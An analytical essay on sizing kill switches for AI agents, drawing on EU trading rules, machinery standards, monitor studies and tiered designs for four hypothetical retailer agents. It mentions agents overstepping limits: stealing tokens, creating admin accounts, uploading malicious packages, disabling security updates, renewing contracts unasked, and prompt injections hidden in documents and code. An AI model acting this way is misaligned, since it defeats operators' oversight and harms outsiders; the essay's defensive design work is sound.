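The European Commission requires a firm to be able to immediately withdraw orders that have not yet led to a trade in an emergency. The firm must be able to withdraw all or some of these orders, from all or some of the trading venues it uses. This covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and any clients. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm behind each order and the trader, desk or client responsible.

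The duty does not cover completed trades. A firm in Knight's position could cancel orders still waiting at the exchanges, but would still hold the shares it had already bought. The European Commission covers such positions in a separate article, which requires alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions.

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms can comply with Article 12 without linking all their systems to a single button. A firm may combine switches and written procedures to suit its own systems, provided that a single decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a commercial product that lets users cancel orders by trader, account, stock symbol or algorithm. Users must then confirm, which could delay the cancellation but might prevent someone from cancelling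 the wrong orders.

Other articles of the regulation set measurable requirements. Monitoring systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Each year the firm must test its systems and controls with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It must also have a circuit breaker that disables a trading system after a preset number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it. Such a breaker might have stopped Knight's old code early if Knight had set the limit low enough.

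Article 12, like the Secure Controls Framework, sets no time limit and says only "immediately". This is a less serious weakness in Article 12, because an examiner can check whether a particular order has gone from the exchange. But the examiner still has no figure for deciding whether ten seconds is too slow.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have their own switch. They must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request if it is technically unable to do so itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. A firm that has lost control of its systems can therefore still get its orders cancelled. A payment company could offer the shop a similar way to cancel refunds that the company has accepted but not yet paid.

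### Standardising the result and leaving the design open

A standard can specify a product's function (what it must do), performance (how quickly or reliably it must do it) or design (how engineers must build it). Machinery and trading rules concentrate on function and performance. The table compares the two sets of rules on the six questions for a kill switch, using the European rules for trading.

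| Question | Machinery | Algorithmic trading in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop? | A person sees an emergency and presses the button | The firm's judgement, helped by alerts; preset limits on repeated executions |
| Who may order it? | Whoever can reach the button | Staff with access, whom compliance officers can contact at all times |
| What is cut off? | A section of machinery chosen in advance | Any or all unexecuted orders |
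| How fast? | At once or after controlled braking, depending on the risk | "Immediately" for cancellations; five seconds for alerts |
| What state is left? | No dangerous movement, no new hazard and no restart before a reset | No disorderly market; a plan for the positions that remain |
| How is it tested? | Verification and validation of each safety function | Yearly stress tests at twice the recent peak |

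Both fields set some design requirements. ISO 13850 has requirements for the stop device, including its red colour, which make sense because someone who has never seen the machine may need to find the button. The EU's trading rules specify particular checks, such as a maximum order value. But a press builder can still choose between electrical and hydraulic controls, and a trading firm can write its software however it likes.

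An AI standard could follow the same approach by setting a deadline for the payment system to refuse a stopped agent's requests. CrowdStrike might meet the deadline at its gateway and JetStream by revoking access rights, so the "design standard" that TechTarget says is missing would not have to favour either product.

### How far the comparison holds

One objection is that machine builders and brokers had an easier task. A machine has a power supply to cut and a known safe state, and an exchange receives orders in a standard format, while agents have neither advantage.

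Machines vary more than the objection implies. They can run on electricity, compressed air or hydraulic pressure, and the magnetic chuck becomes dangerous if it loses power. Machine builders agreed that each builder should work out the safe state for its own machine and design the stop to reach it, rather than use one safe state for every machine. The operator of a refund agent or a cold store could do the same, although it would have to consider payments or stock as well as movement.

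Cutting the power is harder to imitate for an AI agent. The nearest equivalent is revoking the agent's credentials, which several companies may have issued. A standard would therefore have to require a list of those credentials before it could require anyone to cancel them within a set time.

The objection is stronger for trading. Firms may use different systems to reach different exchanges, which is why ESMA does not insist on unified software. But on every exchange, an order that is still waiting is clearly distinct from one that has led to a trade, and the firm can ask the exchange to cancel it while it waits. An agent's actions have no such waiting stage in common. A payment may wait for hours, but a database may delete a record as soon as it receives the agent's request.

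An operator could make some of an agent's actions cancellable, like unexecuted orders, by sending all the agent's requests through a gateway that holds the risky ones for a short time. A stop would cancel everything in the gateway's queue, and a tester could check that the queue was empty. This would work for refunds, which can wait a minute. It would work less well for a coding agent that makes hundreds of small changes, because holding each one would slow the agent down. It also would not cover actions that bypass the gateway.

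A more serious difference is that an AI agent may try to get around its controls. A press does not do this, and Knight's software only repeated a mistake, which made it easier to contain in this respect. In July, by contrast, OpenAI's agents stole login tokens and created an administrator account. A failure rate for worn switches and broken circuits, such as one in 10 million hours, is little help in predicting how well a kill switch would withstand an agent that was looking for weaknesses in it.

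The European Commission requires trading firms to simulate cyber-attacks on their systems every year. This is a partial precedent for testing a kill switch, where the attacker could be a capable model with all of the agent's credentials and instructions to keep working after the stop.

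## Whether business value or possible harm should set the level of sophistication

Machine builders ignore what a machine earns when they decide how reliable its emergency stop must be. TechTarget, by contrast, advises considering an agent's business value when choosing a kill switch. It gives no reasons, but an argument for the advice is easy to construct, and parts of that argument are sound.

### The case for value

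Controls cost money. According to DataRobot's *How much guardrail does your AI agent need?*, every policy check uses time, computing power or somebody's attention. The computing can be cheap; the guardrail tested in *AgentGuard* added only 2.5% to a coding agent's average cost. Staff time is probably the larger expense, because people have to write the rules, run the drills and answer alarms at night. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), in *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*, notes that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. A company with fifty agents and one security engineer has to choose which agents to add controls to first.

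Valuable agents also tend to hold more authority. A shop gains more from an agent that issues refunds than from one that only suggests them, so the most valuable agents are often given payment keys and permission to change records. Their failures can therefore cause larger losses, and more work piles up when someone stops them. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch on a widely used model could cause economic harm if people triggered it too aggressively. An operator's switch can do the same on a smaller scale, so it seems that a valuable agent should have a better one.

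Engineers in other fields do consider money when deciding how reliable a safety system must be. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, explains that safety systems in process plants protect production, equipment and the company's image as well as people and the environment. Some of these systems must be more reliable to prevent economic or environmental damage than they would need to be to protect staff alone.

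The weak point is that more valuable agents tend to have more authority, but not always. TechTarget's practical steps don't rely on this link. The first step is to define the agent's risks, including its access to networks and data, its autonomy and the effect of its failures on the business. The business then uses this assessment, which doesn't include what the agent earns, to choose the type of switch. A business that follows the advice on both value and risk will have two rankings of its agents and no instruction for cases where they differ.

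### Two agents that value ranks wrongly

Suppose a company has an agent that merges duplicate supplier records once a month and saves $50 of clerical time. The employee who set it up gave it an administrator's key to the whole database because that was quickest. According to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent working, but they tend to give broad access, and people leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. If business value set the level of sophistication, this agent would get the company's least sophisticated switch, or none. But the agent, or anyone who found its key, could delete every customer record.

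The agent runs so rarely that people may forget it exists. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on a risk framework from the Kantara Initiative, a digital-identity organisation. The framework's list of dangers includes identities left behind after a company retires an agent, dormant credentials that someone can exploit, and "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities grow while its authorisation stays the same. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more. A retired agent has no business value, so a ranking by value would leave it out.

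Low value does make this agent easy to control. A mistaken stop costs $50 at most, so the company can stop the agent at the slightest suspicion and let its key expire after each monthly run. Replacing the key with one that can edit only supplier records would cost very little and might reduce the possible harm more than any switch would.

Suppose a consultancy has an agent that drafts bids worth $2 million a year. It reads approved documents and produces text, and staff check each bid before sending it. Gulf News' opinion piece *AI’s kill switch* distinguishes the risks of drafting an email to a supplier from those of sending it, and the risks of checking an invoice from those of paying it. If the consultancy's agent starts writing nonsense, staff can throw the drafts away, so a switch that works in a fraction of a second would prevent no more harm than one that takes ten minutes. Losing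 the agent the day before a deadline is a bigger risk to the consultancy, and a backup model would help with that more than a better switch.

This holds only if the agent can do nothing but draft. If it also reads other clients' files, one client's prices could turn up in another's bid. Staff who receive 200 drafts a day may also stop reading them before they send them, in which case the agent is effectively sending the bids itself.

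Business value is a fair guide to how sophisticated a kill switch should be when the agent produces that value with the same authority that could do the damage. A refund agent that handles twice as many refunds saves about twice as much labour and can lose about twice as much money per minute. It is a poor guide when the value comes from something else, such as well-written bids, or when the agent's credentials allow more than its job requires. NIST advises companies to fit agents' authorisations to "business value and risk tolerance". If a company did so, ranking its agents by value and by possible harm would give more similar results, but NIST also finds that early users of agents have put new features and immediate value ahead of security.

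Possible harm is harder to measure than revenue, and it depends on the consequences of a fault as well as its likelihood. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that two agents equally likely to fail can differ in how much they need someone to step in. Opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, but sending an email to the wrong person may not be. The paper therefore compares the expected results of stepping in and of letting the agent continue. A company can make a similar comparison for a whole year.

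### When a better switch pays for itself

An upgrade to a kill switch is worth buying if:

incidents per year × loss avoided per incident > annual cost of the upgrade + false stops per year × cost of each false stop

The large retailer in the earlier example lost $24,000 to a faulty refund agent before the stop took full effect, and a circuit breaker could have held the loss to $800. The breaker would save $23,200 per incident, or $46,400 at two incidents a year. Suppose the retailer can choose between a breaker that stops the whole agent and one that quarantines single sessions. The prices below are illustrative.

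| | Stops the whole agent | Quarantines single sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| False stops per year | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of each false stop | $8,000 | $1,000 |
| Total annual cost | $63,000 | $31,000 |
| Loss avoided | $46,400 | $46,400 |
| Net result | −$16,600 | +$15,400 |

The coarse switch is cheaper but is the worse buy, because each false stop leaves every customer waiting. It would pay for itself only with three or fewer false stops a year, while the finer switch would do so with up to 21. The coarse switch would be the better choice if the retailer expected no more than one false stop a year.

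The table assumes that both switches avoid the same loss. That may overstate the benefit of the finer one, since a fault in the agent's instructions will reappear in the next session. The retailer could set the switch to stop the whole agent after several quarantines in a row. Even if the retailer lost some money before then, the finer switch would pay for itself as long as it avoided more than $15,500 in losses per incident.

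The agent's value affects this calculation mainly through the cost of a false stop. If the agent's value doubled and nothing else changed, each false stop of the whole agent might cost $16,000, and the coarse switch would cost $111,000 a year to save the same $46,400. Higher value alone is therefore a reason to stop an agent less often, and it justifies paying for a better switch only if that switch interrupts less good work.

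The calculation counts harm as the loss a switch avoids. If each wrong refund were $400 instead of $40, an incident would cost ten times as much, and even the coarse switch would easily save more than it costs. Speed would also be worth more, because every minute saved would prevent a loss of $8,000 instead of $800. Independence from the agent would become more valuable too. Suppose a switch fails in one incident out of ten because the agent's credentials reach the control plane. That weakness costs an average of $2,320 per incident with $40 refunds and $23,200 with $400 refunds. The larger sum could pay for separate accounts and machines.

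Value therefore argues for a finer switch, and possible harm for a faster and more independent one.

| | Little possible harm | Great possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Low value** | A simple off switch | A fast, independent switch, which can be blunt |
| **High value** | A precise switch, which can be slow, and a backup for the agent | A switch that is fast, independent and precise |

Vendors' sales arguments fit this division. JetStream's chief executive, Raj Rajamani, told Help Net Security that companies hold back on AI largely because they cannot stop one runaway system without affecting others. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot makes a similar point about large organisations.

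### How many false stops to expect

Six false stops a year is a demanding target. If the refund agent handles 50 sessions a day, the target allows one false stop in about 3,000 sessions. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models as monitors on 4,033 recorded agent runs from five safety benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 11.5% of the safe runs and failed to flag 22.2% of the unsafe ones before the harm occurred. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures were 17.5% and 18.0%. At Claude Sonnet 5's rate, the refund agent would have nearly six false stops a day. Benchmark runs are probably harder to judge than ordinary refund requests, but the rate would have to be about 350 times lower to meet the target.

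A buyer who considered only harm could do even worse. In the same comparison, a monitor called ShieldAgent missed 4.7% of unsafe runs, the fewest of any monitor, but it also flagged 65.3% of safe runs.

Accurate detection doesn't guarantee a useful trigger either. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict which runs would fail. It scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When they let it interrupt agents, by undoing the last step or adding a warning, one agent's success rate fell by 26 percentage points because the interruptions caused failures in runs that would have succeeded.

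Let *r* be the share of failing runs that an interruption rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it ruins. Interrupting helps only if the agent's failure rate without it exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a trial on simulated household tasks, interruptions rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, which few businesses would accept, and even then interrupting it helped by only 2.8 points in the full test.

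Vasudev and colleagues count completed tasks, so a wrong answer counts as much as a wrong payment of $400,000. Their warning about interrupting agents therefore applies more to stops meant to improve the work than to stops meant to prevent damage. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on what a stop saves. They studied simulated robots that someone can stop and reset. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts before the needless resets wasted more than the detector saved. This limit is so low because stopping a failing robot saved only the rest of that attempt. It would have been higher if the robot had been about to break something expensive.

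A company can measure its own monitor's error rate before connecting the monitor to a switch. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks, which is large enough to reveal a monitor that ruins half of an agent's good work but far too small to confirm a rate of one mistake in 3,000. To confirm that rate, the retailer would have to run the monitor for months without letting it stop anything, and have staff check each alarm.

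### How process plants count false stops

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) reports that IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in process plants, requires the specification of each safety function to state a maximum rate of false stops as well as the required reliability. Ye adds that safety engineers often neglect this rate. False stops halt production, but they also make the plant less safe, because operators lose trust in the system and bypass it, and because each restart is another chance for human error. Safeguards can also make agents less safe. In seven of the 300 runs in *AgentGuard*, the guardrail led to unsafe behaviour that had not occurred without it.

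Making a shutdown more reliable can also make mistaken shutdowns more frequent. Suppose a valve that shuts off a pipeline closes by mistake once in ten years. With two such valves, the flow still stops in an emergency if one of them sticks, but mistaken closures double to two in ten years. Plants can limit the problem by voting, for example by requiring two of three sensors to agree before the system trips. If each sensor gives a false reading once in ten years, and only a tenth of the false readings affect all the sensors together, Ye's formula gives about one false trip a century.

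An operator could likewise require two of three monitors to agree before stopping a valuable agent. The benefit depends on the monitors making different mistakes, and three monitors built on the same model would probably make similar ones.

The savings from fewer false trips pay for this extra equipment. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a manual for plant-management software, describes a calculation that compares the cost of additional hardware with the yearly losses it would avoid, and treats the purchase as justified if the return exceeds 15%. The calculation rarely includes safety, since a false trip leaves the plant in a safe state. Risknowlogy's *The Spurious Trip Level™ Concept For Safety Functions* proposes a separate scale for false trips, on which a function needs a higher grade the more a false trip costs. Both methods use business value where it belongs, in deciding how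 much to spend on avoiding unnecessary stops.

### Losses that the company does not count

The decision rule includes only losses that the company expects to bear. Suppose an agent that updates customer records leaks some of them twice a year. Each leak costs the company $10,000 in staff time and costs its customers $30,000 in fraud. A $31,000 switch that prevented both leaks would save the company only $20,000, so the company would not buy it, even though it would save the company and its customers $80,000 in total.

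Companies' AI agents have already harmed outsiders such as Hugging Face. TechRadar reports that more than 2,000 malicious packages were uploaded to the public software library RubyGems in May, and that researchers attributed them to a swarm of OpenAI agents. TechTarget's risk assessment would probably miss such harm because its questions are about risks to the business.

Rare disasters are also easy to leave out of the calculation. A 1-in-500 chance each year of losing $20 million should add $40,000 a year to the case for a better switch, nearly as much as the retailer's two ordinary incidents. But a company that relies on its own records will usually count this risk as zero, because it has never had such a loss. If the company has only $2 million in assets, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is only $4,000 a year. Creditors and victims bear the rest. Averages are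 also a poor guide for a loss of this size. A prudent company would first decide which losses it must never risk, and would use the rule for the others.

### Liability, insurance and legal minimums

If customers could recover the $30,000 from the company, the company would include it in its calculation. Liability can therefore correct that calculation, but only if the victim can identify the operator and the operator can pay. The law is also unsettled. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told a conference that legal protection against agents' fraudulent online purchases now comes from credit-card rules. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports her remarks and adds that the law on delegation was written for estate agents and other human representatives. Agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials, which can make it impossible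 to tell what acted and for whom.

Insurance turns a rare, large loss into a yearly premium, which is much harder to overlook. An insurer could also charge less for an agent with a tested switch. But it would need to estimate the chance of a disaster, and companies have not run agents long enough to provide much of a record.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes applying insurers' methods to an agent's controls. Before the agent takes an irreversible step, software puts a cautious price on the risk. If a reserve covers that price, the software deducts it and the step goes ahead. Otherwise, the software substitutes a safer action or refers the matter to a person. If the shop set a reserve of $1,000 and priced the risk of each $40 refund at $4, the agent could issue 250 refunds before someone had to look. Riskier payments would use up the reserve sooner, whereas an ordinary limit on the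 number of payments doesn't account for risk. This is a research framework, and the shop would still need an insurer willing to cover the agent.

A legal minimum doesn't depend on victims finding the operator or on the operator's assets, and a regulator can check the switch before anyone is hurt. US legislators have introduced several bills since July, and ITPro reports that one, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents. A flat minimum would burden small companies most, since $25,000 a year is trivial for a large retailer and may exceed everything a small shop gains from its agent. The minimum would be fairer if it varied with what the agent can do. A small shop with a drafting agent would then have to meet very few requirements. If its agent held thousands of customers' card details, it would have to meet the same requirements as a large company, because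 the customers would suffer just as much.

### Tiers by access and authority

DataRobot proposes tiers of this kind, based on what data an agent can reach, what it can change or trigger, what authority it works under, how reversible its actions are and how far a failure could spread. The tiers don't take into account what the agent earns. DataRobot sells software for running agents, so it gains if companies buy more controls, but it also says where they can do without them.

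| Tier | What the agent can do | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Read approved or low-sensitivity data, without consequential actions | Checks on what enters and leaves |
| Elevated | Reach sensitive data, contact outsiders or affect later work | Also rules for each tool, narrow permissions and detailed records |
| High impact | Change important records, move money, run code or take steps that are hard to reverse | Also fixed checks outside the model, a named route for escalation, human approval where required and a full audit trail |

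These tiers rank the two test agents correctly. The $50 record-merging agent falls into the highest tier because it holds an administrator's key. The $2 million drafting agent needs only the baseline, or the elevated tier if it reads clients' confidential files. DataRobot also advises reassessing an agent whenever it gains a tool or permission, which would catch the identity drift on Kantara's list.

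NIST takes a similar view in its ten tenets for agent identity, published on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that organisations should apply them according to the risk of an agent's transactions, its surroundings and the data, tools and skills it can use. This fits with NIST's earlier mention of business value, which concerned how much access to grant. For example, business value can justify giving an agent a payment key, but the risk determines how closely to guard that key.

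Risk also includes likelihood, which DataRobot's table omits. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, makes each organisation responsible for assessing the likelihood and impact of a compromise before adopting security measures. A company needs to estimate likelihood for its own spending decisions, but a common minimum standard may work better without it. A company that wants a cheaper switch can always argue that an incident is unlikely, whereas an auditor can check an agent's permissions against a list.

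The highest tier is too broad to determine a kill switch's design. An agent that pays $40 refunds and one that sends $400,000 to suppliers both belong there because they move money, but a minute's delay in stopping the second costs far more. DataRobot asks companies to name who may suspend an agent but sets no time limit for doing so. Each operator would still have to calculate its own losses per minute, then use the agent's value to decide how much of its work a stop should interrupt.

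## Proportionate designs for four agents

A company that runs several agents can give them all the same basic controls, then add more for agents that could do more harm, rather than design each switch from scratch.

### What every agent needs

Even an agent that only reads documents should have six things:

- A named owner, because someone has to know what the agent is for and decide whether it may run again after a stop.
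- Its own identity, so that staff can see which agent acted and cut off that one alone.
- Credentials that staff can revoke, because ending a task may leave its tokens working in other systems.
- A spending limit, because even a read-only agent runs up a bill each time it calls the model.
- A manual stop, for faults that nobody wrote an automatic rule to catch.
- A log, because staff cannot put right what they cannot reconstruct.

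The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, similarly recommends issuing all agents' identities from one central system and tying each to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. For a kill switch, the owner should be a person, because a supervising agent may have the same fault as the agent it supervises.

The same controls help when the company retires an agent. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists kill switches among the decommissioning measures in its *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for government agencies. Many organisations seem unprepared to retire agents. Only 21% of those in a Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for it, according to Digidai's blog post *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop*.

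### Four agents at one retailer

Suppose an online retailer with 200 employees sells $360,000 of goods a day. Its search assistant answers employees' questions from handbooks and product documents. Its support agent issues about 300 refunds a day. Its coding agent edits the software behind the website and puts the changes live. Its payment agent releases about 40 payments a day to suppliers, worth $400,000 in total.

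The figures in the table are illustrative. TechTarget doesn't vary its advice on speed or testing by type of agent, so a company has to work out its own numbers. The target time runs from the order to stop until the last protected system refuses the agent's requests. The cost of an outage is mainly the staff time lost or needed to do the agent's work by hand.

| | Search assistant | Refund agent | Coding agent | Payment agent |
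|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reads approved internal documents | Pays refunds of up to $200, with limits of 50 an hour and $15,000 a day | Edits code and deploys it to the live website | Releases up to $500,000 a day to approved suppliers |
| Worst plausible failure | Shows employees a confidential file | $15,000 a day in wrong refunds until someone notices | Website down for eight hours, losing $120,000 of sales | $500,000 sent to a thief |
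| Reversibility | Nothing to restore, but nobody can undo a disclosure | The retailer may recover some refunds | Good for code; for data, only as far as the last backup | Poor once the money has left |
| Business value per year | $150,000 | $330,000 | $500,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of an hour's outage | $75 | $90 | $250 | $30, or $2,000 just before the bank's deadline |
| Trigger | Employee's report or spending limit | Refund limits, a monitor or an employee's report | Forbidden command, changed security setting or jump in website errors | Payment without a matching invoice, or new bank details |
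| Who may stop it | Owner or IT help desk | Any support or warehouse employee | Automatic rule or any engineer on call | Automatic rule or anyone in finance |
| What the stop cuts | The assistant's login | Permission to refund, then the login | Permission to deploy, then all credentials and running tasks | Access to the bank, and all payments in the queue |
| Target time | 1 hour | 1 minute | 10 seconds | 1 minute, with a 30-minute hold on payments |
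| Fallback | Ordinary document search | Request form handled by staff | Engineers restore the last working version and deploy by hand | Two finance employees pay urgent invoices at the bank |
| Drills | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Monthly, and yearly with the bank |

The search assistant can have a slow switch because it changes nothing and only employees see its answers. But if someone saves the salary list in a shared folder, the assistant may show it to anyone who asks about pay. OpenAI's guide for companies notes that reading sensitive data may change no system, but the disclosure can't always be undone. A faster switch would do little to help, because the first answer already reveals the data. The retailer would do better to limit each answer to documents that the employee asking could already open, as IMDA recommends for agents in general.

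### From reading to refunds

The refund agent needs a faster switch because a fault costs money every minute. At its limits of $200 per refund and 50 refunds an hour, an hour's delay could cost $10,000, while a minute's delay would cost about $167 on average. It also needs automatic limits because losses start before any customer or employee has reason to report a problem. Few companies seem to have such limits. In the survey that Digidai cites, only 11% of respondents said their systems would automatically block an agent that exceeded its scope.

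More people are allowed to stop the refund agent than the search assistant, because more people are likely to see the signs of a fault. The retailer can afford some mistaken stops, since a needless pause costs about $90 an hour. Quarterly drills suit this agent because its limits go out of date as prices, promotions and refund rules change. One drill should come shortly before the busiest season, when the retailer is most likely to have just raised the limits.

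### From refunds to live software

A dollar limit caps the refund agent's losses, but no such limit applies to the coding agent. One bad change can take down a website that sells $15,000 of goods an hour. The coding agent also works on the same kind of systems that run its controls. The payment company can hold the refund agent's limits, where that agent cannot change them. For the coding agent, the retailer has to build that separation itself by running the control plane on accounts and machines the agent cannot reach.

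The ten-second target is based on how fast the agent works. If it runs a command every five seconds, a stop that takes a minute lets through 12 more commands, and one that takes ten seconds lets through two. Even a ten-second stop is too slow if the first command deletes the order database, so the retailer has to keep backups out of the agent's reach and require a person to approve deletions. The table's estimate of $120,000 assumes it has done both. If the agent could also read customers' card details, its worst failure might well cost more than the payment agent's.

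A jump in website errors is a useful trigger, but it cannot catch every fault. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. A website run this way would have fewer interruptions, so an alarm based only on errors would not go off. The table therefore also lists changes to security settings.

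The coding agent is the most valuable of the four, so its switch must be able to withdraw permission to deploy while the agent goes on writing and testing code. Shutting the agent down completely would protect the website just as well, but it would cost $250 an hour in lost work, and engineers might hesitate to do it on a vague suspicion. With the narrower stop, they can check the agent's work and deploy it themselves.

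The agent's surroundings change every week, so a successful drill in January is little evidence that one would succeed in March. OpenAI recommends holding drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, with scenarios that include a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The data-transfer scenario is particularly useful here because engineers who practise only for outages may not know how to tell whether data has leaked.

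### From live software to supplier payments

The payment agent needs more than the simplest switch because its mistakes can be hard to reverse. Engineers can usually restore what a bad deployment breaks, but the retailer needs another bank's help to recover money paid to a thief. This matters more to the design than the agent's business value, which is the lowest of the four. The agent saves the retailer one clerk's salary, less than half of what the search assistant is worth.

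The potential harm therefore calls for an extra safeguard, a check before the money moves. The retailer holds every payment in a queue for 30 minutes, and the agent cannot release it. A second person confirms any change to a supplier's bank details. A stop order blocks new payments and cancels everything in the queue. With this hold, a one-minute switch is fast enough, even though the possible loss is larger than the coding agent's. Without it, a faulty agent could send the full $500,000 before anyone noticed, and even a ten-second switch would not recover any of it. If the checks take 20 minutes of staff time a day at $30 an hour, they cost $2,500 a year.

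This agent's main trigger is a payment that does not match an approved invoice, because limits on amounts and recipients are not enough. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a new contract.

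Timing matters more for this agent than for the others. Digidai imagines a payroll agent that begins recommending bad corrections six minutes before the pay run closes, when staff need to know whether they can stop the agent and still pay everyone. Switching off the retailer's payment agent for the morning costs $30 an hour, but an hour lost before the bank's deadline could bring $2,000 in late fees. Two finance employees therefore need their own bank logins and some practice. IMDA warns that employees can lose skills they leave to agents, so the monthly drill should include paying a batch of invoices by hand.

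Some companies may decide against having such an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude the last two agents and probably the refund agent. The payment agent's figures give that advice some support, because if the retailer lost $500,000 more often than about once in eight years, the agent would cost more than it saved, even before the retailer paid for any controls. The case against the coding agent is weaker, because that agent is worth much more and engineers can reverse most of its mistakes.

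Dayos, a Singapore software company, varied its IT-support agent's authority by task. IMDA reports that the agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets and requests for access, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and deployments to live systems. One agent can therefore have several levels of authority, and the highest-risk tasks need no kill switch because the agent is never given them.

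Dayos sorted requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. These are good criteria, but Dayos seems optimistic in treating password resets as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again in a minute, but the impostor may already have copied the employee's files.

### What moves an agent to a higher tier

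An agent can come to need a better switch even if its model and instructions stay the same. This could happen to the search assistant in several ways.

A new tool is the most obvious reason to revisit the design. If the retailer lets the assistant send email, a confidential file can leave the company. A supplier's document might contain hidden instructions to forward the retailer's price list, and an hour would be far too long to wait for a stop. The assistant would need a stop target at least as fast as the refund agent's one minute, along with a fixed list of people it may write to. OpenAI advises companies to review tools in combination because access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages are more dangerous together than apart.

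Wider access to data can also raise the tier. An assistant that gains access to personnel files still only reads, but it can now disclose much more. The retailer might cut the target from an hour to five minutes and run drills every quarter.

Permission to call other agents is easier to overlook. If the assistant can pass requests to the refund agent, anyone who persuades it to request a refund may receive the money, even though the assistant still has no payment key. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls this a "confused deputy", in which a user with few rights gets a more powerful agent to act for them. The assistant should be in the same tier as the most powerful agent it can instruct, unless that agent checks whether the person behind the request is allowed to make it.

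Some changes happen without a decision by the company. OpenAI warns that a read-only connection to another program may gain the ability to change records after an update. The retailer can block newly added actions until the agent's owner has reviewed them. As IMDA points out, an agent that controls general-purpose tools such as a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them, so its tier depends on which accounts are logged in.

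The retailer should assign the new tier and run that tier's drill before it grants the permission. If the need is temporary, it can grant the permission for a fixed time. For example, if a product recall requires refunds of up to $1,000, the retailer can raise the refund agent's limit until that evening and have a finance employee watch the agent until then.

Agents can also move down to a simpler switch. OpenAI's guide describes a coding agent that a developer asks to fix a bug. Text hidden in the code tells the agent to install unapproved software and turn off a security test. Because this agent can only propose changes, and separate rules block unsafe ones, the attack gets no further than a draft. The retailer's coding agent would need a much simpler switch if it lost permission to deploy and someone cancelled the old deployment keys.

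### Several weak agents with one strong power

Assessing agents one at a time may miss what they can do together. Suppose the retailer splits its payment agent's work among three simpler agents. The first reads suppliers' emails and updates their records. The second matches invoices to purchase orders and marks them as approved. The third lists the approved invoices in a file, which the bank pays overnight. Each task sounds low-tier on its own, but if a thief emails new bank details for a real supplier, the three agents can send him that supplier's next payment without any of them exceeding its permissions.

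The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar chain of agents, each with a limited role, that approves payments. It is concerned that nobody can easily tell which agent caused a mistake.

Splitting work among agents is still sensible. IMDA advises companies to use several agents with narrow roles instead of a single "all-powerful" one, so that an attacker who takes over one agent gains less. But the retailer cannot assume that three agents with narrow roles can do little harm together. To find out what they can do together, it can follow an untrusted message, such as the thief's email, through every agent and record it might affect. IMDA recommends this method, called taint tracing.

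The retailer then needs to know how much harm the message could do before someone independent has to make a decision. OpenAI calls this the "maximum completed effect" and uses it to assess a single deployment, but it works equally well for a chain. Together, the three agents can cause the same harm as the payment agent, so as a group they need the same controls.

Agents in the same company often share records, and almost any chain will lead to money if someone follows it far enough, so every agent could end up in the highest tier. But the tracing can stop at a check that the agents cannot influence. If an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file before new bank details take effect, the thief's email produces only a proposed change, and the first agent can return to a lower tier. The third agent could still put a wrong amount in the file, so it stays in its tier unless a fixed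 rule compares the file with the approved invoices.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, and a person as well when the stakes are high. An agent's approval is a weaker reason to stop tracing than a person's, because a second agent that reads the same forged email may well accept it too.

If the chain goes wrong, the retailer should first block the file to the bank, since no money leaves without it. Staff then need to freeze the supplier records, or the chain will pay the thief on the first night after it restarts. The switch should stop all three agents together, so that nobody has to work out first which one was deceived.

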